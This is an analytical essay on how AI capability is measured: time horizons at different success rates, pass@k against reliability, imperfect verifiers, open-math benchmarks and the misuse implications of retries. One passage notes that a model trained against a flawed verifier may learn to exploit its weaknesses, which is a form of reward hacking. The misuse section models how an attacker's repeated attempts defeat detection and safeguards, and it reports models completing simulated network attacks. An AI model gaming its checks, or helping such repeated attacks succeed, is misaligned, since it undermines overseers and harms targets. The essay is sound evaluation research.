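Dated results give an estimate of how long it takes models to go from a 50% to an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached an 80% horizon of slightly more than an hour a year later. By Lee's figures, GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of about three hours in August 2025. About seven months later, METR measured an 80% horizon of about that length for Mythos Preview.

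The lag should equal the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizon ratios of 5 and 10 give lags of about eight months and a year, which agrees with the dated results. With the older doubling time of seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 3.9 would give a lag of 14 months.

For the 99% horizon, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If horizons at every success rate keep growing at the same pace, it is a little under two years with a constant failure rate and about three years with k = 0.6.

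These lags apply to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In November 2026, Naam used internal company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

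Part of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix issues in METR's own software. A task that takes a newcomer an hour may take an employee who knows the code only a few minutes. Even a factor of 18 would not explain the whole gap, and real tasks are also messier than METR's.

### The dispute over the 50% threshold

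In May 2026, after METR published its figure for Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He accepted that Mythos Preview could solve most of METR's tasks by that standard, but pointed out that plenty of room for improvement remained at 80% and even more at 95%. He had made a broader complaint a year earlier in *The latest AI scaling graph*, which also objected to using human completion time as the measure of a task's difficulty.

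METR prefers 50% mainly for statistical reasons. Measuring a 99% horizon requires distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, according to the limitations note. An agent that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time. It would complete 30 tasks without a failure 74% of the time, so a perfect score on 30 tasks would prove little. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If faulty scoring made 2% of them impossible, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

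METR also argues that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This is a reasonable defence of the graph as a measure of progress, at least for success rates up to 80%, but it doesn't address Marcus's point about current performance. Someone deciding whether to hand over a two-hour task needs to know how often the agent will fail at it, and METR accepts that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

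Raising the threshold wouldn't fully meet the objection either, because an 80% horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. GPT-5's average success rate on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours was only about half, but it passed many of those tasks every time. METR could measure reliability in the sense of pass^k with the runs it already makes, by reporting the task length at which a model passes, say, half the tasks on all six attempts.

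### Human reliability as the threshold

Because people also fail long tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with METR's human contractors at each task length instead of requiring the same success rate at every length. A model's horizon would be the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses the human one, with the model more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

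In METR's data, the contractors had a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes, and their fitted success rate at 16 hours was 22%. GPT-5 outperformed them on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, roughly twice its own 50% horizon. Horizons measured by this comparison with the contractors doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The essay therefore argues that fixed thresholds understate progress towards human performance.

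The measure becomes unstable when the two curves are almost equally steep, because a tiny change in either can move the crossing point far. For Opus 4.5, the curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this figure literally and tries a stronger human baseline, with 50% success at 16 hours. The crossing point for Opus 4.5 then drops to 36 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in the same month. Because one assumption about people can change the result this much, the measure can't yet show how close a model is to human reliability.

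The human data are also weak for this purpose. METR has said that the contractors had too little incentive to finish long tasks and often failed for reasons unrelated to the work. In Kwa and colleagues' data, only 286 of 558 human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human sample as very small and biased. Better-motivated contractors would probably succeed more often, which would shorten models' horizons by this measure.

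The human curve also combines results from different people. It estimates how often a contractor from METR's pool completes a task, while a model's curve comes from repeated attempts by the same system. If some contractors can do a task and others can't, the pool may have a 50% success rate even though each person would get the same result every time. Measuring how reliable individuals are would require each person to do several comparable tasks, different enough that they couldn't rely on remembering the answers.

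## Choosing the best of many attempts

A low success rate matters less to someone who can try again and recognise a good result, though recognising one is usually the hard part. Peak performance is a fair guide to what such a person can get, including someone with harmful aims, if they have the resources for repeated attempts and the failures do little damage to them.

### Thousands of attempts at each problem

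In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. They measured "coverage", the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which is the same as pass@k. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

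Coverage often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. It would have risen much faster if all the problems had been equally hard. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every software issue, 250 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. A problem with success probability p typically takes about 1/p attempts to solve, so making ten times as many attempts adds solutions to problems whose p is about a tenth as large. A steady rise in coverage over several powers of ten in attempts therefore means that the values of p are spread over a similarly wide range.

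Repetition was sometimes cheaper too. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But repeated attempts didn't always help. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. One of the smallest, Pythia-160M, reached 57% coverage on the MATH set of mathematics problems, up from 0.27% with one attempt, though the answers are short enough that chance may have helped.

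### Why voting stopped helping

Test suites can pick out working programs, and proof checkers can pick out valid proofs. Math word problems have no such tool, so Brown and colleagues tried three other ways to choose an answer: the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those ratings. With one Llama model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, while the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

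Voting stops improving because extra attempts only make the result of the vote more certain. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. That wrong answer usually wins a vote over ten attempts and almost always wins one over 10,000. A reward model can in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but it has to rate that answer above every wrong one, and the number of wrong ones grows with the number of attempts.

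A test suite judges each program separately, so one working program among thousands is enough. For the programming tasks, though, the tests that selected the programs also graded them, so the 56% counts any faulty program that passed as a success. Brown and colleagues found that the test suite gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues when they ran it repeatedly on the same code. They also found that on 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

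### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A verifier that wrongly rejects good answers mainly increases the number of attempts needed. Wrongly accepting bad answers is worse, because more attempts can't correct the error. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied what happens when someone keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer.

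Suppose that p is 5% and that the verifier accepts every success and 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 succeed and the verifier accepts them all. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 failures. So about 49% of the accepted answers are wrong, and this share stays the same whether the person is willing to make ten attempts or a million. If f is the share of failures that the verifier accepts,

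share of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The table keeps f at 5% and changes p.

| Success probability | Accepted answers that are correct | Average attempts until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 83% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 51% | 10.3 |
| 1% | 17% | 16.8 |

A verifier that is good enough for a system that usually succeeds can be nearly useless for one that rarely does. If a system succeeds on 5% of attempts, the verifier must accept no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers for 99% of accepted answers to be correct.

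Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval. They made at least 200 attempts per problem with each model, kept the programs that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran those on a much larger hidden set. The accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

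The share of accepted answers that are wrong also grows with more attempts, because easy tasks usually get an accepted answer first, leaving mostly hard ones. Suppose half the tasks have p = 50% and half have p = 1%, with the same verifier as before. After one attempt at each task, 87% of the accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets an accepted answer, and 56% of these are correct. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after four attempts at a task.

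Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to try at all. The limits were low largely because of problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise them.

### Sixty-eight open problems with a fixed budget

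Mathematics is a good place to use peak performance because a proof checker is nearly a perfect verifier. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI companies have used them to show what their models can do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of these conjectures into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check.

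Five models each made one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68.

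| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra needed a larger budget for each attempt, and perhaps more attempts, to solve the three extra problems, since every success on them cost more than $300. It succeeded every time on the two problems that it solved within the fixed budget. Those solutions also varied. Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

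Astra also attempted 56 of the other conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, its average success probability on those 56 was below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. One more attempt at each would then solve at most one on average.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The successful attempts cost only about $4,600, or 2% of the total, so someone who saw only the successes would badly underestimate the cost of finding them.

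Despite failures on this scale, some of the problems were within AI's reach. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

### From 700 problems to four new solutions

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's catalogue then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its verifier was a language model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the count at each stage.

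| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Given to the agent | 700 |
| Answer passed the agent's own verifier | 212 |
| Mathematicians could grade the answer clearly | 200 |
| Answer was technically correct | 63 |
| Answer addressed the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Solution appeared to be new | 4 |

Most of the mathematicians who first checked the answers were not specialists in the relevant fields. They narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

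The verifier accepted 137 fundamentally flawed answers. Even if all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, it accepted 22% of the wrong answers, far more than in the worked example above. Someone who relied on it without human checking would have been wrong about two times in three.

Lean would have caught the flawed proofs, but it wouldn't have helped with the next two stages. Fifty answers were valid proofs of statements Erdős hadn't intended, often because the agent misread a technical term or the catalogue's wording was faulty. Of the 13 that remained, nine had solutions in the existing literature. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts searched further. They considered none of the four substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

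The specialist graders sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was correct. Four of five accepted Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, but the fifth thought one step lacked rigour. They couldn't resolve the disagreement, so the team published the answer from another run. The team disclosed the substitution, but the case shows how a result that appears to come from one attempt can come from a second.

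Larger searches have followed. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) ran a system of cooperating agents on about 3,800 open problems taken from research papers. The system flagged 485 promising answers, and the team estimates, based partly on language models' judgments, that 214 problems were solved. For the 420 problems from one major conference, the team claims only four solutions. It checked these carefully, and the original papers' authors confirmed them, though for two they reviewed only the main idea. Nobody systematically reviewed the answers that the system didn't flag, so they may include other solutions.

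OpenAI's October release was larger, with 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). About half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen. The manuscripts fall into only 372 families of related results, so they don't correspond one to one with problems, and dividing 722 by 4,000 to get 18% would not give a success rate.

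These rates come from different sets of problems, so none of them is a model's success probability on open problems in general. Bloom picked hard and important conjectures, while Aletheia worked through everything left in the catalogue, including problems few people had ever tried.

### Showcases without a denominator

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. An early version of Astra produced the arguments and later formalised them in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, but did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. The programmer Simon Willison noted the omission the same day (Willison, 2026).

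Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao made the general complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can work out a success rate from the announcements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, which have produced the most impressive results but disclosed little about how they got them.

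A company can avoid selecting which problems to report by working on a set that someone else chose. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten unpublished problems from their own research as First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers all ten, and Liu reports that experts judged about five of the solutions correct. The set fixes the number of problems but not the number of attempts at each.

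Problem 1 in the FrontierMath set is a rare example of a striking result for which the number of attempts is known. The problem, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every subset must have a different sum. Astra disproved his conjecture during the benchmark run but exceeded the $300 spending limit, so the result didn't count towards its score. The disproof alone would have given no information about reliability, but the published record also lists the number of attempts, with two successes in four.

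### What a hand-picked success supports

If we know only that a system once solved a problem, and we can rule out guessing and copying, then p, its chance of solving the problem on a single attempt, is above zero. It could be 90% or one in a million.

Knowing the number of attempts helps in estimating the success rate p. The probability that the first success comes on attempt n is p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is largest when p = 1/n. So if a demonstration took 20 tries, the best single estimate is 5%. This estimate is rough and tends to be too high when people stop at the first success. If the true p is 5%, some people will succeed on their first or second try and estimate 100% or 50%, and the estimates average about 16%. Making a fixed number of further attempts after the first success would avoid this bias.

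The estimate also fails when someone has selected the problem as well as the attempt. Suppose a company tries 4,000 problems once each, with p = 0.25% on every one. It can expect to solve about ten. Each of those took a single try, so the formula gives p = 100%, which is 400 times too high. Readers can therefore infer little about p from even an accurate report of "solved at the first attempt" unless they know how many problems were tried.

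Real problems differ in difficulty, and this makes showcased successes more repeatable than that example suggests. Successes come disproportionately from the problems with high p. If someone picks a success at random from a single pass through a set of problems, the chance that a second attempt at the same problem also succeeds is

average of p² / average of p,

which is the benchmark's pass^2 divided by its pass@1. Astra's record on the FrontierMath set gives a value of about 68%, ignoring the differences in budget between attempts. An older result points the same way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems with known answers. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight, so four of the six successes in either run recurred in the other.

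Both samples are tiny, but they are evidence against assuming that a celebrated proof must be a fluke. A showcase may roughly reflect how reliably the system solves the problems on display and still be very misleading about how many other problems it can solve.

### Training on occasional successes

Developers can also use repeated attempts to train the next version of a model. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model makes several attempts at each training task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If it solves the task 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. This kind of training should therefore turn occasional success into reliable success more easily than it creates new abilities.

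Yue and colleagues argued for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after such training. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the original models had higher pass@k when k was large. The original models could already produce most of the trained models' solutions, only less often.

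The two curves can cross. Suppose the original model has p = 10% on every task, roughly as in the uniform domain. Training then produces a model that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, roughly as in the split domain. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 60%, but the trained model gains nothing from retrying, so the original model solves more tasks when each model gets nine or more attempts.

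Two replies appeared the same year. *ProRL*, by researchers at Nvidia, reports that longer training on more varied tasks produced a model that solved some problems the original model had failed in every attempt. Wen and colleagues questioned the measure, because large values of k reward lucky guesses. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model's advantage persisted at large k. Another language model judged the reasoning, so this result also depends on an imperfect verifier.

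The replies show that the pattern Yue and colleagues found doesn't always hold. The fine-tuned model that Milletarì and Kundu tested on business tasks in 2026 fits only half of it. As described earlier, the model became more reliable, but the two curves didn't cross within 20 attempts.

The verifier limits training as well as selection. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers often build training sets by sampling answers and keeping those that pass the verifier. With p = 5% and the verifier from the worked example, nearly half of the answers kept would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues expect this to hold back weak models in particular, and warn that a model may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

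### Whether pass@k predicts later pass@1

If training mostly makes existing successes more frequent, a model's pass@k today should indicate which tasks its successors will do reliably. Results on METR's tasks provide some support for this, since models have reached an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about seven months to a year after reaching 50%. But going from 50% to 80% is a much smaller improvement than going from 5% to 95%.

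A low pass@k has been a poor guide to what later systems can't do. Opus 4.6, released about three months after Opus 4.5, reliably passed the one RE-Bench task that its predecessor had never passed. Astra solved five conjectures among the Erdős problems, and other people and systems solved twelve more within two months of the benchmark's publication.

Estimates of what is "within reach" therefore apply to particular models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* drew on 32 runs of GPT-5 and many runs of other models. It concluded that a hundred more attempts would add little to GPT-5's total, and that the share of problems solved at least once across all models' runs would probably level off below 70%. This is good evidence about how much retrying would help those models, but it doesn't set a ceiling for models with different training.

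If a model has a high pass@k, a trustworthy verifier exists, and the successes aren't guesses, developers can train on the correct attempts, and pass@1 on similar tasks will probably rise. How fast it will rise is much less certain. To measure this, researchers could record one model's pass@k on a set of tasks, keep those tasks out of training, and then test its successors on them with a single attempt each.

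## Which measure bears on misuse

Someone who wants to cause harm with an AI system may not need it to be reliable, because they can run it again when it fails and keep only what works. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) gives the general rule that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, and worst-case performance matters more when one failure can be catastrophic. His example of the first case is scientific work that is easy to check, where a single correct proof settles the question. A person looking for one working attack could be in much the same position.

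Coey also argues that judging AI by its worst performance can be incautious, even though it sounds careful. By the time an uneven system's weakest abilities reach human level, its strongest will be far above that level, so anyone who waits for the weaknesses to disappear will notice the danger late. He is writing mainly about differences between tasks, but the argument also applies to repeated attempts at one task. A model that succeeds at a harmful task once in 20 tries looks fairly safe at pass@1, but much less so at pass@100.

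This case for peak performance holds only if retries take little time or money, the user can recognise a success, and failures do the user little harm. If retries take a lot of time or money, only pass@k for a small k is relevant. A user who can't tell good results from bad ones does no better than pass@1, however many results they collect. And if a failure can end the whole effort, the user may never get to make the later attempts.

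### Succeeding before detection

Suppose that defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d, and that detection ends the effort. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Write S for the chance that the attacker succeeds before the defenders detect a failure. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails without detection with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), which leaves the attacker back at the start with the same chance S. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

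S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Success probability of one attempt | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

With no detection (d = 0), the attacker eventually succeeds, as pass@k implies for unlimited k. With certain detection (d = 100%), the attacker's chance of success is pass@1. On hard tasks, a detection probability of d has roughly the same effect as limiting the attacker to 1/d attempts. For example, when the chance of success per attempt (p) is 5% and d is 10%, the attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding, which is close to the system's pass@8. A pass@1,000 score would greatly overstate the danger in that case.

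Detection protects much less against a reliable system than an unreliable one. Raising d from 0 to 10% cuts the attacker's chance of success by about two thirds when p is 5%, but by only one percentage point when p is 90%. Reliability therefore matters for misuse too, because defenders have few failures to notice when a system rarely fails.

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for imperfect verifiers, since a user who mistakes a failure for a success also stops searching. If the user wrongly accepts a share f of failures, and defenders detect a share d of the rest, then f + (1 − f)d replaces d. If p and f are both 5% and d is 10%, the chance of a real success falls from 34% to 27%.

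In practice, attackers may learn from their failures, which raises p, and defenders may learn from those failures too, which raises d. Detection also doesn't always end an effort, since an attacker who loses one target may move to another.

It also matters who can detect failed attempts. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and ban users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers can't apply these measures universally once anyone can download a model's weights. Only the target's defenders are then sure to have a chance of noticing failed attempts. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers' monitoring may therefore restrain the use of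 a given capability for only a short time, although AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the most recent jumps.

### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours or so. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18.

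With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for p is wide, from about 7% to 65%. The table shows what this range means for someone who can retry.

| True success probability | One try | Three tries | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (low end) | 7% | 19% | 29% | 50% |
| 30% (best estimate) | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 65% (high end) | 65% | 96% | 99% | almost 100% |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 runs. Its interval is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. But the later version also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its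 size is unclear.

These results provide little information about the consequences of failure. AISI notes that its networks have no active defenders and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so d is zero by design. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

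Even a modest defence could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance of stopping the attack at each step. A run that would otherwise complete all 32 steps now finishes 52% of the time, so the chance of success on one attempt falls from 30% to 16%. If failed runs last 18 steps, defenders stop about 30% of them. An attacker who could keep retrying until defenders stop a run would then succeed about 31% of the time, which is hardly better than one attempt on the undefended network.

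One run may also contain many smaller attempts, because an agent can try several approaches to the same step. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per run. On a defended network, failed attempts within a run could also raise alarms. An unnamed speaker in Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* expects that defenders would catch brute-force attacks by AI "pretty easily". This implies that d is high, which AISI's current networks can't test. AISI plans to build new ones with active monitoring and real-time response, which would allow it to estimate d as well as p.

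Retries on these networks are cheap. AISI puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But a low price helps only if p is not negligible. About 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus, yet it got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier.

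### Why AISI reports 80% task lengths

Besides the simulated networks, AISI has a set of shorter cyber tasks that each test a particular skill. It uses them to estimate 80% time horizons like METR's. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes.

AISI presents these horizons as a measure of autonomy but doesn't explain why it chose 80%. One good reason for a high threshold is that real attacks chain many steps together. An attack that needs ten tasks in a row, with one try at each, succeeds 11% of the time if each task has an 80% chance of success and 0.1% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Two tries at each task would raise these figures to 66% and 6%. A 30% chance of finishing The Last Ones corresponds to about a 96% chance of success at each of its 32 steps, if the steps are equally hard and independent. Even one success at a long operation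 therefore requires fairly reliable performance on its parts.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Both models are now near the limit of what the test can measure. Mythos Preview passed every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Peak and reliable performance no longer differ on these tasks, although both models still fail some runs on the simulated networks.

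People can also make up for unreliability by checking each part of an attack before starting the next. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes an International AI Safety Report that stressed that AI is unreliable over long tasks and said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, replied that the risk remains because attackers already use AI for parts of the work. The report's statement about autonomous attacks may no longer hold, since OpenAI has disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations compromised another company's systems.

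Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that a very uneven system may depend on people to bridge the gaps between its strengths, which they regard as a possible protection against loss of control. This protects less against misuse, because a willing person is already there to bridge those gaps. Pass@k on the separate parts is a reasonable guide for an attack under close human direction, but an attack that the system carries out alone needs a high p on every part.

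### Novices in a biology laboratory

Recognising success can be much harder in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. All participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

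The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which participants could attempt as often as they liked over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. The clearest evidence comes from a task in which participants had to choose their own materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with access to a model asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

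A simplified example shows how much it matters whether a user can recognise the right answer. Suppose a project involves ten decisions, and a model gives the right advice on each 90% of the time. A novice who always follows the first answer gets all ten right 35% of the time. An expert who can recognise the right answer, and asks up to three times for each decision, gets all ten right 99% of the time. The novice's result resembles pass^10, while the expert's depends on pass@3. Peak performance is therefore a better guide to what skilled people could do with a model than to what novices could do.

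Novices can still learn from a failed experiment that something went wrong. In one of the tasks, they could send their products for testing and get results within 24 hours. But they can run this kind of check only after doing the work, so each retry takes much longer than asking a model the same question again. Among people with models, those who used them more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

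The models may still have helped. About 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished the core tasks than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

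The study by Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them will change. Better models might give novices fewer wrong answers to recognise. A higher pass@1 would then improve novices' chances without their having to choose between answers.

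### How developers count attempts

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts attempts in several ways. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards exploiting known software flaws, the model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any attempt achieves the final goal. Otherwise it gets credit for every intermediate stage it reached in at least one attempt. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that exposure to older flaws during training may have inflated the result. Astra scored 39% on a version with only flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

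Two other cyber tests have results for both peak and average performance. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how programs function without seeing their source code, and CyScenarioBench consists of long offensive tasks. The single-attempt figures for SRE-Bench come from noze, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Test and counting rule | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
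| SRE-Bench, any of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 59% | 27% |

Allowing four attempts per task on SRE-Bench instead of one raises Astra's score by about 11 points and Sol's by about 13. The extra attempts eliminate 93% of Astra's failures, leaving few tasks unsolved, but only 29% of Sol's. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. Most of its failures must therefore recur on the same tasks, so retrying would help a malicious user of Sol much less than its pass@1 suggests.

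The biology tests mostly report the share of questions that a model answers correctly, which is closer to pass@1. This fits OpenAI's view of the threat. OpenAI expects that a person would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one safeguard. A model that helped only once in 20 tries would be of little use to them.

A model may refuse a question that it could have answered, so OpenAI also gives a score that counts every refusal as a success. On one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% without this adjustment and 90% with it. Only the adjusted score exceeded the warning level of 80%.

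OpenAI reverses the rule when it tests its safeguards. In one evaluation, an attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. This is pass^n applied to the defender, whose reliability limits the attacker's peak performance. If a safeguard independently blocked each attempt 99% of the time, it would hold through 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

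### Thresholds without a success rate

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, sets capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither definition gives a success rate or a number of attempts.

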